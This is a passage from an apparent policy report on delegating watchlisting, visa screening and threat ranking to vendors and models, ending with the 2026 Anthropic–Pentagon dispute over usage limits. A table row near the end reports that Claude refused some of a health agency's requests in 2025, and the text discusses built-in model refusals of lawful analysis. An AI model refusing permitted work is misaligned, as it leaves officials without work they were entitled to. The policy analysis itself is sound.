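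In the same period, Americans sent DHS about 20,000 complaints, of which 289 involved the watchlist. In 21 of these, officials had confused the traveler with someone else. Of the other 268 people, officials removed 88 from the list and downgraded nine. Some of those entries may have been justified when they were made, and people who complain are not typical of everyone listed. Still, reviews changed 36% of the 268 entries, which makes the initial 1% rejection rate less reassuring.

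### Where vendors and models enter

Identity matching is the most routine use. The Transportation Security Administration compares every airline passenger's name, date of birth and sex with the list. The software must allow for different spellings, since an Arabic name may be spelled a dozen ways in English. A strict setting misses a suspect whose passport uses an unfamiliar spelling, and a loose one stops more innocent people with similar names. Face recognition involves the same trade-off. A vendor may build the matching software, but an official should choose the setting, as with the visa threshold discussed earlier.

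Social media analysis is less routine because the software has to interpret what people meant. A post that quotes a militant may be praise, mockery or journalism. Vendors' software also does the searching. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which buys surveillance software from Penlink, wrote in a purchasing document that Penlink's tools find patterns and links that manual searches alone could not feasibly find. A reviewer therefore cannot easily check the results by repeating the search by hand.

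The third use would be to let a model suggest people for nomination. It is not publicly known whether any agency does this for the terrorist watchlist, but company staff may already do similar work. *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the contractor Xcelerate Solutions advertised for an analyst to join a "watchlisting team" supporting ICE. The duties included nominating people or adding to their records, and reviewing nominations already submitted. The advertisement mentions criminal networks and may concern a different list. DHS denies that it runs a database of domestic terrorists.

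If a federal employee examined each of the analyst's nominations and could reject it, the work would probably be closely associated with a governmental function, and so would be lawful under close supervision. The company would in effect be nominating people for the government if officials simply forwarded the analyst's nominations. Reviewing earlier nominations needs even more care, because officials could then be relying on the analyst as the check.

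### AI-assisted visa reviews

Since 2025 the State Department has greatly expanded its monitoring of foreigners who hold or want visas. Losing a visa is different from being put on the terrorist watchlist, but both have serious consequences for the individuals singled out, who often aren't shown the evidence.

The expansion is well documented. A February 2025 State Department cable named the effort "Catch and Revoke", and a federal court in Massachusetts quoted the cable that September. The department announced online activity checks for student and exchange visa applicants in June 2025 and for skilled-worker visa applicants in December. It also said it was reviewing more than 55 million visa holders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules State Department can’t deny visas using Trump travel ban*. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 2,300 people a year, so computers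 must do most of the sorting. But much of that sorting could be ordinary matching against police and immigration records, which requires no AI.

The evidence that the program uses AI is weaker. In March 2025 Axios reported, citing senior officials, that it would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. The department has not published which models it uses, what they flag or how often they are wrong.

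Three labor unions make much broader claims in a lawsuit against the department and DHS. The UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search the posts of every visa holder in the country for views it dislikes, including criticism of Israel. The UAW, best known as the auto workers' union, also represents about 120,000 people in higher education. In October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He found only that the unions could sue and that his court had jurisdiction, so their claims about AI remain unproven.

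Even in the unions' account, State Department officials decide whether to revoke a visa, sometimes after a report from DHS. What matters then is how much those officials check. Testimony in the Massachusetts case described a slower process than the one the unions allege. An ICE official said a team of analysts reviewed the names of about 5,000 campus protesters, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel, and wrote reports on a small fraction of them. Nobody had hired the website, and the procurement rules did not apply to it, but it largely determined whom the government investigated.

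The courts have since ruled on the reasons for revoking visas. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled for Stanford's student newspaper, whose foreign contributors feared deportation for what they wrote, in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026). The judge held that the government's enforcement scheme punished speech for its viewpoint and was unconstitutionally vague, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026). Both defects remain whether a person or a model finds the speech. But Inside Higher Ed reported that a judge in Washington threw out a suit over social media checks on student visa applicants.

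A vague term like "hostile attitudes" is a problem for delegation as well as for free speech, because software cannot search for such attitudes until someone decides which words and images count as hostile. If officials leave that decision to a vendor's engineers, the engineers determine which opinions put a person's visa at risk.

### Ten million people and a hundred threats

Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are real threats. Its model catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged is a threat.

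The model makes about 10,001 mistakes in 10 million cases, so its vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate. But a program that never flagged anyone would make only 100 mistakes and be 99.999% accurate. Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a search for something very rare, so an agency should ask what share of the flags are correct.

| People screened | Real threats | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
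|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 already under suspicion | 50 | 0.1% | About 50 | About 10 | 83% |

The last row shows that the same model would be useful if investigators already had some reason to suspect the group of people they were screening. When they screen the general public, a flag is at most a reason to look further. Courts have never put a number on reasonable suspicion, but a 1% chance that someone is a threat seems far too low, so a flag alone should not support a nomination.

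A reviewer who rejected every flag unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every threat. Suppose careful reviewers recognize 95% of the real threats and wrongly confirm only 5% of the innocent people. They would list about 94 threats and 500 innocent people, so the share of innocent people would fall only from 99% to 84%. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Reviewers who read the same ambiguous posts might well make the same mistakes and confirm more than 5% of the innocent people.

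Nothing distinguishes those 500 people from the 94. A defendant in a criminal trial could explain that a suspicious payment was for a cousin's wedding, but someone on a watchlist cannot do so without knowing that the payment counted against them. If the model gave only a score, even an official with full access might not know what needed explaining. The agency also suffers, because few of its mistakes come to light and it cannot learn from the rest.

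### Which steps the law reserves

Barring someone from flying clearly meets the FAIR Act's definition of inherently governmental work. The Act does not define liberty by the constitutional test in *Elhady*, which an agency might cite to argue that the lower lists do not affect liberty. Deciding how much suspicion justifies searching someone at every border crossing is also one of the value judgments that the Act reserves for officials. The better view is that officials must decide every listing, including the exceptions.

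A company may compare names, translate posts and assemble files, but it must not accept nominations, define what counts as support for terrorism or decide how many innocent travelers it is acceptable to stop. A nomination is formally only a recommendation, but if the center still rejects as few as it did in 2013, nominating someone is nearly the same as listing them. A named federal employee should therefore make each nomination after reading the underlying evidence.

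The same limits make sense for a model that the FBI built itself. The model could reasonably clear obvious mismatches on its own, such as a six-year-old who shares a suspect's name, but it should not add anyone to a watchlist. The center should also test its reviewers with planted errors, as described earlier for visa officers.

### Whether models would make listing more consistent

The best argument for giving models a larger role is that people are inconsistent. Two analysts may disagree about the same file, agencies may interpret reasonable suspicion differently, and an analyst may be stricter in the week after an attack. A model could apply one standard to every file. It could also compare each form with the case notes it is based on, which might have exposed the mistake about Ibrahim within a day.

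But consistency is valuable only if the standard is right. If one analyst mistakes a common charity for a terrorist front, some of that analyst's nominations will be wrong, but if a model makes the same mistake, everyone who gave to the charity is at risk of being wrongly nominated.

An agency that wants to rely on this argument should first measure how often its analysts disagree about identical files, to learn how large the problem is. It should then have an independent tester run the model on old cases whose outcomes are now known, including people later cleared, and compare it with analysts who see the same evidence. The results should show whether errors fall more heavily on particular nationalities, religions or kinds of name.

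A model's false-flag rate is easier to test than its catch rate. If a model flagged none of 3,000 innocent people, the agency could be fairly confident that its false-flag rate was below 0.1%. Showing that the rate was below the 0.001% in the table would take about 300,000 innocent people with none flagged. Showing that a model catches 99% of threats would take about 300 real cases without a miss, three times as many as the example's whole population contains. Attackers also change their methods, so old cases may be a poor guide. Any vendor that claims a 99% catch rate for terrorists should have to explain where its test cases came from.

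Using the model only to find entries to correct requires much less evidence. It could search for records that nobody has reviewed in years, conflicting dates of birth, or people listed only because of a link to someone who has since been cleared. An official would still decide whether to remove each name, so a false alarm would waste some of that official's time but wouldn't make a traveler miss a flight.

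## Ranking threats for investigation and response

Threat prioritization means ordering people, cases, cargo or alerts so that officials know which to look at first. Agencies rank many more people and things than they put on watchlists. A high rank carries no formal status and may disappear the next day. But most agencies can examine only a small share of what they receive, so a ranking also determines what they leave unexamined.

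### How a ranking system works

A system that ranks cargo, for example, usually works like this:

1. The agency collects data, such as the importer's name, the route and the results of past inspections.
2. Someone chooses the outcome to predict, perhaps that an inspector would find contraband.
3. Rules or a trained model give weight to each fact and combine the facts into a score.
4. Someone sets a threshold, or officers work down the list until they run out of time.
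5. Officers examine the shipments at the top and decide what to do with them.
6. The results become new data and affect later scores.

Choosing which outcome the model should predict is a policy decision, because "risk" could mean a nuclear device, a load of fentanyl or unpaid duty. Engineers may end up making that decision, since they know which outcomes the records can support. If the records show only where inspectors found contraband before, the model will learn to send inspectors back to the same places.

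The threshold for examining a shipment depends on how bad it is to miss a threat compared with examining a harmless shipment. If officials think one missed weapon is as bad as 200 wasted examinations, they should examine any shipment with more than about a 1-in-200 chance of containing a weapon. A model that treated the two errors as equally bad would flag only shipments that probably contained a weapon, and there might be no such shipments. An engineer who leaves that default in place has made a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

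A ranking can reinforce itself when the response to a high score raises later scores. ICE used an algorithm called Hurricane Score to estimate how likely people in its monitoring program were to abscond. Mackler (2026) explains in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that the score took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring someone. Stricter monitoring therefore raised a person's score, which could justify even stricter monitoring.

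### The 49,000 cases nobody examines

Suppose an agency receives 50,000 shipments a week and can examine 1,000. Its system looks for two warning signs: an importer with no trading history, which weapons smugglers often use, and a port that drug smugglers favor.

| Warning signs | Shipments | Shipments with contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 5, of either kind |
| New importer only | 900 | 10, all weapons |
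| Suspect port only | 900 | 10, all drugs |
| Neither | 48,100 | 5, of either kind |

If a new importer adds 60 points and a suspect port adds 40, officers will examine the 100 shipments with both signs and the 900 with only a new importer. If an engineer swaps the two weights, officers will examine the same 100 shipments and 900 with only a suspect port, so 90% of the shipments they examine will be different.

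Both versions find 15 of the 30 shipments with contraband, so an accuracy test could not show which is better. The first finds more weapons and the second finds more drugs. Choosing between them requires deciding whether finding weapons or finding drugs matters more, a value judgment that the FAIR Act reserves for government employees.

The Act lets companies give advice, and a vendor's ranking is advice for the 1,000 shipments officers examine, since an officer can open a container and disagree with the score. The other 49,000 enter the country because of their rank, and no official considers whether the rank was right, so the vendor's claim to be only advising is much less convincing for those shipments.

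The vendor is right that someone has always had to sort the shipments, and that officials knew 49,000 would go unexamined when they hired enough staff for 1,000 examinations. But officials accepted only that number, and the weights determined which shipments went unexamined. Under the discretion test in the 2011 policy letter, a contractor may not make that choice without set limits and real oversight. A company may run the sorting, then, but officials have to approve the weights or set a range for them.

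### Cargo at the border

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used its Automated Targeting System to score cargo since 1999. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) describes how it works for containers that arrive by sea. Each rule carries a weight, and the total determines whether a shipment is classed as low, medium or high risk. Officers must review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and must hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research resolves the concern. They can also pick out low-risk shipments.

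Government employees seem to make most of the policy choices. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, the rules draw on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. In GAO's account, the contractor, a consulting firm, mainly measured performance. It devised the measures in 2006, and its contract ended in July 2011. After that, CBP did not consistently have staff to do the assessments. It had introduced new weights early in 2011 and did not measure how well they worked until about 18 months later.

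The results were poor. The system had given a high-risk rating to only 6.3% of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat, and to 3.6% of the examined shipments in which they found none. Officers were therefore less than twice as likely to find a potential threat in an examined shipment rated high risk as in one that was not.

These figures need some caution. Nobody had ever found a real terrorist weapon in a cargo container, so CBP had to use other discoveries as stand-ins. The figures also leave out the medium-risk class, which officers had to review anyway, and they are now 14 years old. CBP's choice of weights is harder to excuse, because it estimated how much work five versions would create but could not show that the one it picked was better at finding threats than the one it replaced.

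CBP scanned about 4% of the 13.4 million containers that arrived in fiscal year 2011, but it did not rely on the ranking alone. Almost all containers passed through radiation detectors, and five of the six targeting units that GAO visited made sure an officer looked at the data on every shipment, whatever its score. A brief look at a record is much weaker than an examination, but it gives the officer some chance to notice what the weights missed.

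More recent audits suggest that CBP still has trouble defining what it is looking for. In 2015 it adopted a measure that required its large scanning machines to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers. Benedict (2026), reporting to Congress for GAO in *Border Security*, said that CBP had never clearly defined "high-risk" and so had not reported results. CBP officials told GAO in January 2026 that they had replaced this measure with others, such as how long the machines are out of service. GAO expects the new measures to help CBP manage its equipment, but they will not show whether officers are examining the riskiest cargo.

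The system also applies rules to travelers, and a false alarm delays them and intrudes on their privacy. FedScoop's *Pre-flight screening programs need better metrics, baselines* reported a GAO finding that CBP had no data-driven way to tell whether its pre-flight targeting of travelers was working.

### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In 2013 the Chicago police tried ranking people by their risk of involvement in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and police commanders decided what to do about the 426 people on the first Strategic Subject List. The police planned to reach them before a shooting happened.

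Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because some officers used the list to look for suspects. Commanders had received little guidance on how to use it.

Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list. But the list had 426 people on it, so they were killed at nearly 50 times the rate of the city as a whole. The top of a ranking can include people at unusually high risk and still miss more than 99% of the victims, because most victims come from the much larger group below the cutoff.

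Later versions scored about 400,000 people. The police stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticized the scores as unreliable and objected that the model could count arrests against people who had not been convicted. The researchers who built the model had no obvious profit motive, so the problems came mainly from officials who adopted a ranking before deciding what it was for.

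### Palantir's software for immigration enforcement

ICE officers use a Palantir tool called ELITE to find people they may deport. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* explains that an officer can draw a boundary around a neighborhood on a map and see the potential targets inside it. Each target has a file and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be at the address shown. Some addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which disclosed the tool's role in January 2026.

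DHS describes the tool much more narrowly in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its public AI inventory. The department says that ELITE extracts addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, that officers check the results, and that the tool is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. DHS therefore decided that ELITE is not "high-impact", a label that brings extra testing and oversight.

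This repeats the argument about advice, which DHS applies inconsistently. Officers also verify by hand the results of a CBP tool for analyzing social media, yet DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* classifies the tool as high-impact.

The other evidence also points to a larger role for ELITE. The user guide that 404 Media obtained calls it a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites sworn testimony that officers have used it to find "target rich" areas. If a team chooses a neighborhood this way, the ranking affects people who are not in the system, because officers may question anyone there. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape, according to NHPR's *ICE can't make warrantless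 arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026).

The address score predicts where someone is, but it doesn't measure whether that person is dangerous. Suppose a team has time for one visit and must choose between a man with an assault conviction, whose address scores 30, and a woman who overstayed her visa, whose address scores 95. A team that sorts by the score will visit the woman. ICE may prefer that, since the visit is more likely to end in an arrest, but it would be putting ease of arrest ahead of danger. Officers can also filter by criminal history, so the outcome depends partly on which filters they use and on the software's default sort order.

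In a 2025 contract notice, *Investigative Case Management*, ICE asked Palantir for a prototype called ImmigrationOS that would include "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization". The notice listed gang affiliates, violent criminals and people who overstay visas as priorities, and it covered Palantir's configuration and engineering work as well as software licenses. ELITE seems to belong to the same group of products, though its exact place in the contracts is unclear.

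Naming the priorities was the official's job, and ICE did it in that notice. But ICE did not rank the three very different groups there or specify how to weigh a violent record against how easy someone is to locate. If Palantir's engineers settled that while configuring the software, they made a decision that the law reserves for officials. They did ordinary technical work if ICE staff set the ranking and checked the result, but the public record does not show which happened. According to 404 Media, supervisors approve the targets officers select, but that comes after the ranking has determined whom the officers consider.

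ICE would also find it hard to replace Palantir. It awarded the company about $30 million of work on ImmigrationOS without competition, calling Palantir "the only source capable" of providing it, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*. Tang (2026) reported in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that in October 2026 ICE canceled a competition for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the system to Palantir's platform. An agency that can't easily replace its vendor needs its own staff who can read and change the ranking rules.

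Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of ELITE like the one of Chicago's list. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on its accuracy or on how officers review its results. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported that the tool comes on every deportation officer's phone and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires. According to Mackler, the DHS inspector general has found more generally that the department has not done enough to show that its AI meets the rules on testing and risk. That finding covers paperwork and controls but not how often any tool is wrong. A study that followed a sample of ELITE's leads to see how many were correct would be more useful.

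ICE's plans for social media would leave far more material unseen. Mackler reports that the agency intends to hire nearly 30 contractors to look for leads and has bought access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. If each contractor read 1,000 posts a day, together they would see about one post in 270,000. The platform's settings would almost entirely determine whom ICE heard about, and officials would see only what the contractors passed on.

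### Sorting cyber alerts

Computer networks generate far more security alerts than analysts can read, so commercial software usually scores them first. Ignoring the wrong alert can do serious harm. In 2013, security software warned the retailer Target about an intrusion, but Target's staff did not act in time, and the attackers stole about 40 million card numbers.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, helps protect civilian agencies' networks. Under its Einstein program, officials gave contracted internet carriers descriptions of known threats, and the carriers blocked matching traffic. The carriers had little discretion because the government chose what to block.

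A January 2016 GAO audit found that Einstein's detection rules covered only 29 of the 489 known vulnerabilities GAO checked in common software, or about 6%. Better ranking would not have fixed this, because a system cannot rank an attack that never triggers an alert. CISA has since moved to newer tools, including the Cyber Analytic and Data System, but a comparable public figure for how much they miss is hard to find.

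CISA also has to choose which victims to help first. It publishes the factors it uses to score incidents from 0 to 100, including the effect on the victim's services, the type of information lost and the difficulty of recovery. This is a good model for other agencies because outsiders can see what officials think matters, and a vendor could calculate the scores without setting the priorities.

Automatic action is much easier to justify against cyberattacks than in immigration enforcement. An attack can spread in seconds, and a program that blocks a suspicious internet address may stop it before an analyst has opened the alert. If the block is a mistake, someone loses access to a website and complains, and an analyst can lift it in minutes. A wrongful arrest can't be undone, and the man arrested may lose his job before anyone corrects the mistake. Officers also rarely need to act within seconds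 of seeing a name on a screen.

Some cyber responses are harder to undo. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The software had deep access to those computers so that it could stop attacks quickly. An agency should therefore let software block an address or isolate one laptop automatically, but require an official's approval before it disconnects a hospital or a power plant. The agency should also test a vendor's updates on a few machines first.

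### Setting the criteria and sampling the rest

Officials can let a model rank cases if they control its ranking criteria and check what it leaves out. Controlling the criteria is fairly simple with a system like CBP's, because an official can read the weights. A modern model may have billions of internal numbers that nobody can read this way, but officials can still write down which outcomes matter and how much, and compare results. Before a vendor's update takes effect, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same 50,000 cases. If 900 of the top 1,000 changed, an official would need to know why before approving the update.

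Checking the unseen cases is difficult. Suppose the cargo agency in the earlier example gives 100 of its 1,000 weekly examinations to shipments chosen at random from the rest. About 0.03% of those contain contraband, so the random checks would probably find one or two such shipments a year. Examining 100 more of the new importers' shipments each week instead would find about 58 a year. And if the random checks found nothing all year, as many as 28 shipments with contraband could still be getting through each week.

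A better method is to choose some of the shipments to examine using a second ranking with different weights. If the agency used those 100 examinations on shipments from the suspect port, it would find as much contraband as before, and officials would learn that they had been overlooking a group as risky as the one they were examining. A few random checks would still be worthwhile, because only they could reveal a warning sign nobody had thought of. For very rare threats, the agency can also add invented cases to the data and see where they rank. CBP had run about 26,000 mock shipments through its system by May 2007, according to GAO.

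Random checks are useful only if officers do them properly. GAO's *Customs and INS*, an audit of random inspections of travelers begun before the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that inspectors did not always follow the sampling rules or inspect people thoroughly enough. The agencies' estimates of how many violators they missed may therefore have been wrong.

Sampling also has to be more limited when the cases are people. Investigating a random person intrudes on someone nobody has reason to suspect, whereas opening a random container delays a shipment. An agency that ranks people can have an official review a sample of the low-ranked files it already lawfully holds, without contacting anyone or collecting more data. That would show whether the model had overlooked something in the file, but not whether the file was wrong.

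## Who sets the limits: the vendor, the agency or Congress

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon excluded the company as a security risk. Pentagon leaders said they were defending the principle that officials, not companies, decide how the country fights. A fixed restriction that both sides know about before signing a contract is usually consistent with that principle, because officials can buy from another vendor. But a vendor takes a decision away from officials if it decides whether to allow particular operations, alters a model they already use or cuts off their access.

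### From the January strategy to the designation

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

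Secretary Hegseth turned the demand into general policy in an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026. He wanted "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts and access to new models within 30 days of their public release (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

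Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These arguments were partly about what Claude could safely do, but Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security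 and the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

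### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One lets the Secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also held that the supplier-exclusion statute is aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on a contract term.

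The government's reasons changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and it based its case on distrust of the company. Michael had also written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

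The second statute, from 2018, is broader. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this statute on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

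Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Officials need vendors to be frank about what their products cannot safely do, and a vendor that fears exclusion may say less. The majority was right that updates carry a risk, but every AI vendor trains new versions, so that risk alone does not show why the Pentagon should exclude Anthropic.

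On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, even though the California court has set the other one aside.

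### What other vendors agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The terms OpenAI disclosed, which the procurement law specialist Tillipman has analyzed, allow any lawful use and refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a term that forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services.

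The two companies' limits cover similar subjects but differ in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions of its own. OpenAI's limits refer to laws that the Pentagon interprets first, and a company that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. The word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon more latitude. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign smuggling network and it also produced detailed profiles of 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had not intended to monitor them.

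OpenAI says its main protection is technical. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company controls access, monitors use and can update the filters that check for forbidden uses. Tillipman points out that nobody has explained which term prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

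The public knows less about the other agreements. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says only that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft clause would forbid AI systems from refusing an analysis because of a vendor's discretionary policies. If other agencies follow, a company with Anthropic's limits might have few federal customers left.

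### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The removal order should have ended the Pentagon's use of Claude by about September 1. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven, the military's main targeting platform, had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 11 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. He named as replacements models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and others such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

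Toh and Mullins, however, wrote on October 26 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems, but those reports date from March, so they don't contradict what Michael and Sankar said in the fall. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had written the risk assessment behind the exclusion, and Sankar's company sells the platform.

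Claude most likely left Maven by the summer and most other classified systems by early October. No outsider has confirmed that every copy is gone, and the Pentagon may still be using some of Anthropic's products. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

Removing Claude also does not ensure a good replacement. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But preference and speed don't show how accurate a model is, and nobody has published a comparison of how often each model was wrong on the same intelligence.

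### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that the military answers to the President, and through him to voters, whereas a company's executives answer to neither. Michael has said that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". Another argument is practical: officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know it will work, and they cannot discuss terms of service with a vendor while troops are in danger. In May the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

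Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decline two uses it thought unsafe or wrong, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A company often knows better than its customers where its product fails, and few people would want a manufacturer to sell a part for a job it believed would kill bystanders. The weaker part of Anthropic's position is the limit based on values. Unlike a limit based on reliability, it has no test that a better model could pass.

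Critics fault both sides for bargaining in private over questions that belong to the public. Tillipman calls the result "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without a hearing or a vote. OpenAI, for example, revised its surveillance terms within days after a user boycott and an open letter from employees, and Altman announced the new wording on X. Goodwin and Salem think the public should worry that a company's resolve, and not law or oversight, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. This is somewhat overstated, because the military's own policies also restrict such weapons, but a company's resolve is a poor safeguard when its competitors can accept the terms it refused.

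Contracts are still a good way to carry out policies that public bodies have already chosen. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use purchasing to turn legal duties into technical requirements while a system is being designed. For example, a contract could require a targeting system to show every commander how old its images are. But contracts are a bad way to decide how much the government may watch its own citizens, because citizens take no part in the negotiation.

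Congress could settle the largest of these questions by statute, so that every vendor faces the same limits. It should still leave agencies free to drop a vendor. One example, from a Lawfare article, is a future president who wants to leave xAI because it refuses to support civil rights enforcement. The principle that protects the Pentagon's choice of supplier would also protect that president's choice.

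### Applying the rule to both sides

The rule on inherently governmental functions forbids the Pentagon from letting a company decide whether an operation goes ahead. But the rule covers only the government's own decisions. A company still decides what to sell and on what terms, and the rule doesn't require it to permit every lawful use of its product.

The rule's purpose also limits what officials can do after a vendor drops its restrictions. If the Pentagon bought a model for "any lawful use" and let it select people to kill without an official's judgment, neither the vendor nor any official would have made the decision. The Pentagon objected to delegating decisions to a vendor, while Anthropic's objection on autonomous weapons was to delegating them to a model. Both objections can be right, and resolving one does not resolve the other.

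Much of the public argument treated any limit from a vendor as a veto. The table separates five things that a vendor can do.

| What the vendor does | Does it take a decision away from officials? | In the 2026 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to sell | No, unless nobody else can supply the tool | Anthropic offered to help with a switch |
| Restricts use by contract | Not if the limit is clear and fixed; yes if the vendor rules on each case | Two fixed limits, and a claim about case-by-case exceptions |
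| Builds refusals into a model | Only if officials do not know of them or have no other way to do the task | Claude had refused some of a health agency's requests in 2025 |
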